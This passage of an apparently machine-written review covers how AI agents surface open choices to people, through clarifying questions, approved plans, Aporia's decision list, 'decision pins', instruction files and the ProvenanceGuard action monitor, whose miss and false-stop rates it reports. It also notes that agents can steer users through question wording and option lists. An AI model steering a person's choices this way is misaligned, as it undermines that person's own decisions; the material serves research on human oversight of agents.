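The wording of a question can also steer the answer. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. The programme with a certain outcome was chosen by 72% when it was described as saving 200 people, but by 22% when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying. An agent that asks "Shall I book the convenient hotel near the venue, or something further out?" can similarly steer the traveller towards the first hotel.

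Lists of options have a similar effect, because they leave out whatever the agent didn't think of. Claude Code stops most often to offer a choice between approaches, so its users regularly choose among options the model selected. This kind of influence doesn't show up in training against a simulated user, whose goal stays the same however the agent words the question, whereas a real person's goal might change.

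A final objection is that agents draw their questions from their own guesses, which may not include the real gap. CONTRA searches more widely than the other methods but still missed 62% of the facts that annotators had deleted. CLARITI did worse than GPT-5 at noticing gaps that only someone who understands the code would see. An agent that has never considered that the traveller might bring a child won't ask about it, and no calculation about its two hotels will suggest the question.

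An open question, such as "Is there anything else I should know about this trip?", doesn't depend on the agent's guesses. But generic questions did badly in these experiments. In the CIGAsk example, a request for more context produced only a restatement of the query. Simulated users, who hold back details until asked for them specifically, may be harder to draw out than a parent who has just remembered the cot. Real people did respond to open-ended questions in the interviews by Li, Tamkin and colleagues. Those interviews were also closer to the practice of Taylor's librarians, who asked about the purpose of a request before discussing which books might meet it.

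## Recording open choices so that the person can make them

Asking the person works only if the agent thinks of the right question, and the answer often ends up in a long chat that nobody reads again. Other methods record the agent's choices in a more lasting form, such as a plan the person can approve, a list of decisions they can edit or a test they can run. Most of these methods come from programming, where people can check a choice by running the code, so they only partly apply to tasks like booking a trip.

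### Plans that the person approves

Several coding agents can write a plan and wait for approval before they change anything. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code can enter plan mode without permission but has to present its plan for approval before it can leave. Systems differ in how much the person can change the plan. The terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) offers two choices, approving the plan or asking for a revision. *Magentic-UI* (2025) lets people edit the plan before they press "Accept Plan", and *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) let them add, rewrite and split steps.

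Planning takes effort at the start, so it is worthwhile only if it saves corrections later, and some developers say it does. One interviewee in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) preferred a design up front to code changes afterwards. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who built plans with several agents and treated disagreements between the agents as signs of a gap or a weak assumption. In the survey behind *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 50 of 99 respondents mentioned driving the requirements and design themselves, although the survey hadn't asked about control.

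Those are accounts from people who had chosen to work this way. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, observed 24 spreadsheet users, nearly all of them new to spreadsheet agents. Each did two similar open-ended tasks, such as making a household budget and then a personal schedule, one with a prototype plan mode for Microsoft Excel and one without it. In plan mode, the agent asks some questions and then lists up to seven one-sentence steps. If the person skips a question, the agent makes an assumption and shows it in the plan instead of asking again.

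Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions directly, but only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, either by message or in the interface. Only two edited the plan itself, although 14 said they liked being able to. Participants expressed 44% of their requirements in answer to a question and only about 8% after seeing the plan.

The other 14 participants may have agreed with the plan or just accepted it. The questions may have settled what mattered to them, but nobody checked the unchanged plans for assumptions that participants would have rejected on a closer look. Kumar and colleagues believe that planning brought the spreadsheets closer to people's goals, because participants spent fewer turns correcting them (1.4 compared with 2.2). But the finished workbooks had similar content in both modes, and participants were about equally satisfied with them. Plan mode took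 1.6 minutes longer on average. Participants preferred it on nearly every measure, but they had received a longer tutorial for it. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which has since released the feature.

Plans also leave out many choices that people might want to make. In the Excel prototype, the agent's instructions were to omit low-level details, which keeps the plan readable but hides small decisions. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 public software projects for plan files in the folders that agents use for them. They found 85 files in ten projects, 66 of them in one project. The files mostly listed steps, file locations and tests, and none was mainly about clarifying requirements or comparing designs.

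Developers had revised only seven of the 85 files after first saving them to the project. This suggests that few projects keep plans as a lasting record of what someone decided. It doesn't mean that developers accepted the rest unread, because the files don't show any earlier edits and many plans never leave the developer's computer.

### Aporia's list of decisions

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a person can approve a plan without noticing a choice in it. A programmer asks an agent to control who can see which details of papers submitted to a conference. He approves a plan that keeps authors from seeing who reviewed their papers. He doesn't notice that reviewers can still see the authors' names, or that there was a decision to make about this.

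Aporia, their extension for a code editor, instead turns such points into separate yes-or-no questions, such as "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?", and shows five at a time. Each question comes with an argument for each answer and links to the relevant code. The programmer can comment on an answer, and each answer is saved in an editable list called the Decision Bank. The programmer can also add decisions that Aporia didn't ask about. Aporia writes a set of tests for each decision, and when the programmer is ready, it writes the code and runs the tests.

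Fourteen programmers, eight of them students, did one 25-minute task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, both using the same model. With Aporia, they made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to questions and about three times as many decisions overall. The larger figure is unsurprising, since Aporia asks questions constantly and Claude Code asked only occasionally. The overall figure is more interesting but less exact, because the researchers had to divide participants' messages to Claude Code into separate decisions by hand.

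The more useful measure is whether people knew what their program did. After each task, participants described the program's rules from memory, and the researchers compared the descriptions with the code. With Aporia, an average of 4.7% of the described rules contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. Participants described 10 or 11 rules each, so they made about 0.5 mistakes per person with Aporia and 1.3 with Claude Code. The paper also reports that mistakes were 79% less likely with Aporia, an estimate from a statistical model that adjusts for the task and its order. The plain averages imply a reduction of about 61%.

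Participants also left some of their program's rules out of their descriptions, an average of 1.7 per person with Aporia and 2.6 with Claude Code, though this difference could be due to chance. These omissions may be the most important result for delegation, since some of them are probably decisions the person never knew about.

The extra decisions did not raise the workload that participants reported. But one admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions, and others found some questions irrelevant or too detailed. Most participants said they didn't always engage with the tests. Participants rated the Decision Bank 4.4 out of 5 and the tests 3.3, and several used the Decision Bank as a checklist when trying out the program. Three found it hard to change direction partway through. Some said they would prefer an ordinary agent for small edits or when their goals were clear.

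### Decision pins

A test can record a choice only if its result depends on that choice. To check whether generated tests do this, Mitsui made 40 programming tasks, each with one open point and two reference programs that settle it differently. Three models each wrote five sets of tests for every task. In 42.7% of these 600 sets, no test passed on one program and failed on the other. The share ranged from 31.0% to 49.5% depending on the model. A developer who sees all the tests pass therefore often learns nothing about how the agent settled the open point.

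Asking a model to review the finished work helped little. Mitsui gave a model the requirement, the tests and the code, and asked where the code might differ from what the person meant. Only 4 of 30 reviews mentioned the point the requirement left open.

His alternative, a decision pin, is a test that someone has checked for this purpose. It works in five steps:

1. A model lists the points that the requirement leaves open.
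2. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs that settle it differently, and proposes an input.
3. It runs both programs on the input. If the results are the same, it tries again.
4. The person sees the input and the two results, and chooses one.
5. The system saves the point, the input and the chosen result. This record goes into the prompt for later code and also runs as a test on that code.

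One of his examples is a request for a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius. The request doesn't say what should happen if the radius is negative. One throwaway program reports an error, while the other applies the formula anyway and returns −33.51 for a radius of −2. Both return about 179.59 for a radius of 3.5, so a test with that number doesn't distinguish them. With a radius of −2, the person can see the difference immediately and choose the error, and the pin then requires an error for −2.

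CONTRA, which asks only questions whose answers change a program's results, relies on a similar contrast. Pins add a permanent record, so the person shouldn't have to answer the same question twice. But Mitsui hasn't tested whether a system can recognize that a new request raises a question the person has already answered.

With each of two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, the method found an input that separated the two reference programs for 37 of the 40 open points. Some of those inputs were unusable or separated the programs for the wrong reason, which left good pins for 34 points with one model and 36 with the other. Building and running the throwaway programs recovered six points with one model, and only one with the other, that were missed by just asking the model to name the points and suggest inputs.

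To see whether pins constrain later code, he used the 10 or 11 tasks per model on which the model's default differed from the recorded decision. All 210 programs written with a pin in the prompt gave the required result, even when the prompt also contained eleven unrelated rules. However, the pin had shown the model the same case he then tested. On a different input for the same decision, the models followed the pin on all 19 tasks, a general written rule on 18, and a written rule that stated exactly when it applied on all 19. He had said beforehand that pins would need to beat the general rule on both models, and he reports that they didn't. The main advantage of a pin is therefore that it also works as a test.

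On 703 programs written without pins, the tests matched the benchmark's classification 96–97% of the time. One pin's expected value came from a faulty program, so the pin rejected ten correct programs. Another did not distinguish accidental crashes from deliberate errors, so it accepted four programs that crashed.

This is a preprint by one independent researcher, who discloses that he used a language model to draft the tasks, write the experimental code and draft the paper. The 40 tasks are single short functions. He didn't measure how much effort step 4 takes, which could be considerable. Only 37–40% of the points that survived step 3 concerned the point he had inserted, so a person would also have to judge the others, which may not matter to them.

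### Standing instructions

People can also record decisions in a standing instruction file, often named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which a coding agent loads at the start of each session. These files typically hold build commands, coding conventions and workflow rules. Abubakar and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on whether the files improve agents' work as mixed. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, however, agents reliably followed explicit rules in the files when the surrounding code conflicted with them.

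A recorded decision should help most when the agent couldn't infer it from the code. Dillon and Varanasi (2026), in *Context-Augmented Code Generation*, tested this with eight tasks in an invented web application. One task was to add a button that exports data. The team had decided that every export must go into an audit log, but this requirement didn't appear in the code. Claude Code followed 46% of such decisions (weighted by importance) with access only to the code, and 95% when it could also consult a tool containing the team's recorded decisions.

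The researchers work for the company that makes the tool. The second setup also wrote a detailed specification before coding, which they acknowledge probably contributed, and had a longer time limit. They didn't compare the tool with a plain instruction file listing the same decisions, which would show whether the agent needed the tool or just the information. Their table shows that Claude Code alone missed three of the eight decisions visible in the code at least once, although they claim it followed all of them.

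Standing rules can also interfere with one another. One of Mitsui's twelve written rules said that a function should keep the type of number it receives, so one function should turn the decimal 3.5 into 29.75. Another said that invalid input must cause an error. With all twelve rules in the prompt, both models treated the decimal as invalid and returned an error. Removing the rule about invalid input fixed this, but removing any other single rule didn't. Neither rule mentions the other, and when he asked both models to find conflicts between the rules, each missed this one in all five attempts. Running the saved input shows the wrong result immediately.

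This is a single pair of rules, and most of his deliberate attempts to create such conflicts failed. Still, a rule about "invalid input" or "risky purchases" leaves the agent to decide what counts as invalid or risky, so the person has decided less than they think.

### Tracing each action to its source

The previous methods rely on someone having identified the open choice before the agent acts. ProvenanceGuard applies the traceability test that She and colleagues propose to each action just before it happens, and stops any action that fails. It ignores actions that only read information. For the others, a language model performs up to three checks:

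- **Tool:** whether the chosen tool fits the step the agent is trying to carry out.
- **Parameters:** whether each value that should come from the context, such as a recipient or an amount, actually does.
- **Interpretation:** whether the context supports only one action. The model doesn't see the agent's proposed action here, so that it can't simply find reasons for it.

The researchers compared this with asking the same model in one step whether the action was misaligned. They tested both methods on records of agents at work from two benchmarks and averaged the results over 11 models. In the first benchmark, where most requests lacked necessary information, the one-step judge missed 44.3% of the runs containing an unjustified action, and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. In the second, which has a wider mix of errors, the one-step judge missed 32.4% and ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7%. ProvenanceGuard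 also interrupted fewer of the runs in the second benchmark in which the agent had done its task correctly (13.0% compared with 31.2%).

It is less clear how often ProvenanceGuard stops an agent needlessly. The first benchmark had only 34 runs without an unjustified action, and ProvenanceGuard interrupted 14.5% of them, compared with 10.9% for the one-step judge. The difference isn't statistically significant, but with so few runs it could hardly have been. The rate matters because most ordinary actions are probably fine. If 50 of every 1,000 tasks contained an unjustified action, ProvenanceGuard would, at these rates, correctly stop 49 of them and needlessly interrupt about 138 others. Nearly three in four interruptions would then waste the person's time.

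The interpretation check is also strict because it doesn't weigh how much a choice matters. Taken literally, it would stop a travel agent from choosing between an aisle and a window seat as readily as from choosing between two bank cards. It also can't check content that the agent is supposed to write. In the Virginia Tech study, where students wanted to see an e-mail before the agent sent it, ProvenanceGuard could have confirmed the professor's address but not the wording. If the agent's plan misreads the request, the first two checks can still approve steps that fit the plan. Checking each case costs about one cent and takes a few seconds.

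### What each method leaves to the person

Developers can also look for choices once the work is done. *Rasoi* (2026) presents a prototype that visualizes how an agent has changed a program's structure, such as which parts now connect to which, and recommends showing these views only when the developer is evaluating a change. Reviewing afterward helps with choices that first emerge during the work, but by then the person can only accept them or have them redone. Redoing part of a program may be easy, but replacing a non-refundable hotel booking is expensive.

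| Method | What the person receives | What it asks of them | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan mode | A short outline before work starts | Reading it, and answering any questions | Small choices, and those that arise during the work |
| Aporia | An editable list of decisions | Many yes-or-no answers | Points nobody raises, and choices that tests can't check |
| Decision pins | Two results to compare, and a lasting test | One choice for each point found | Points the model doesn't list |
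| Standing instructions | Agents that know earlier decisions | Writing the rules and keeping them current | Anything nobody wrote down, and rules with unclear limits |
| ProvenanceGuard | A stopped action | Attention only when it intervenes | Generated text and misread plans |
| Visual comparison | A picture of what changed | Inspecting finished work | Choices that don't affect the structure |

Plan mode, Aporia and pins, like clarifying questions, all depend on a model to identify the open choices. A person can add to the list, as when the question about reviewers' names reminds the programmer in Aporia's example that he wants authors' names hidden too. A standing rule written by someone with more experience, or a general checklist for the type of task, could fill gaps that both the person and the model miss.

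Pins come closest to letting someone choose before they have a settled preference, because they show the consequences of each option. An agent booking a trip could do the same by showing two offers that differ in only one respect, such as a refundable and a non-refundable rate for the same room. The traveller can then decide whether the refundable rate is worth €15 more, without first needing a general policy on refunds. If the agent saves the answer, it should also save the circumstances, since someone who pays extra for flexibility before a conference may not want to do so on every trip.
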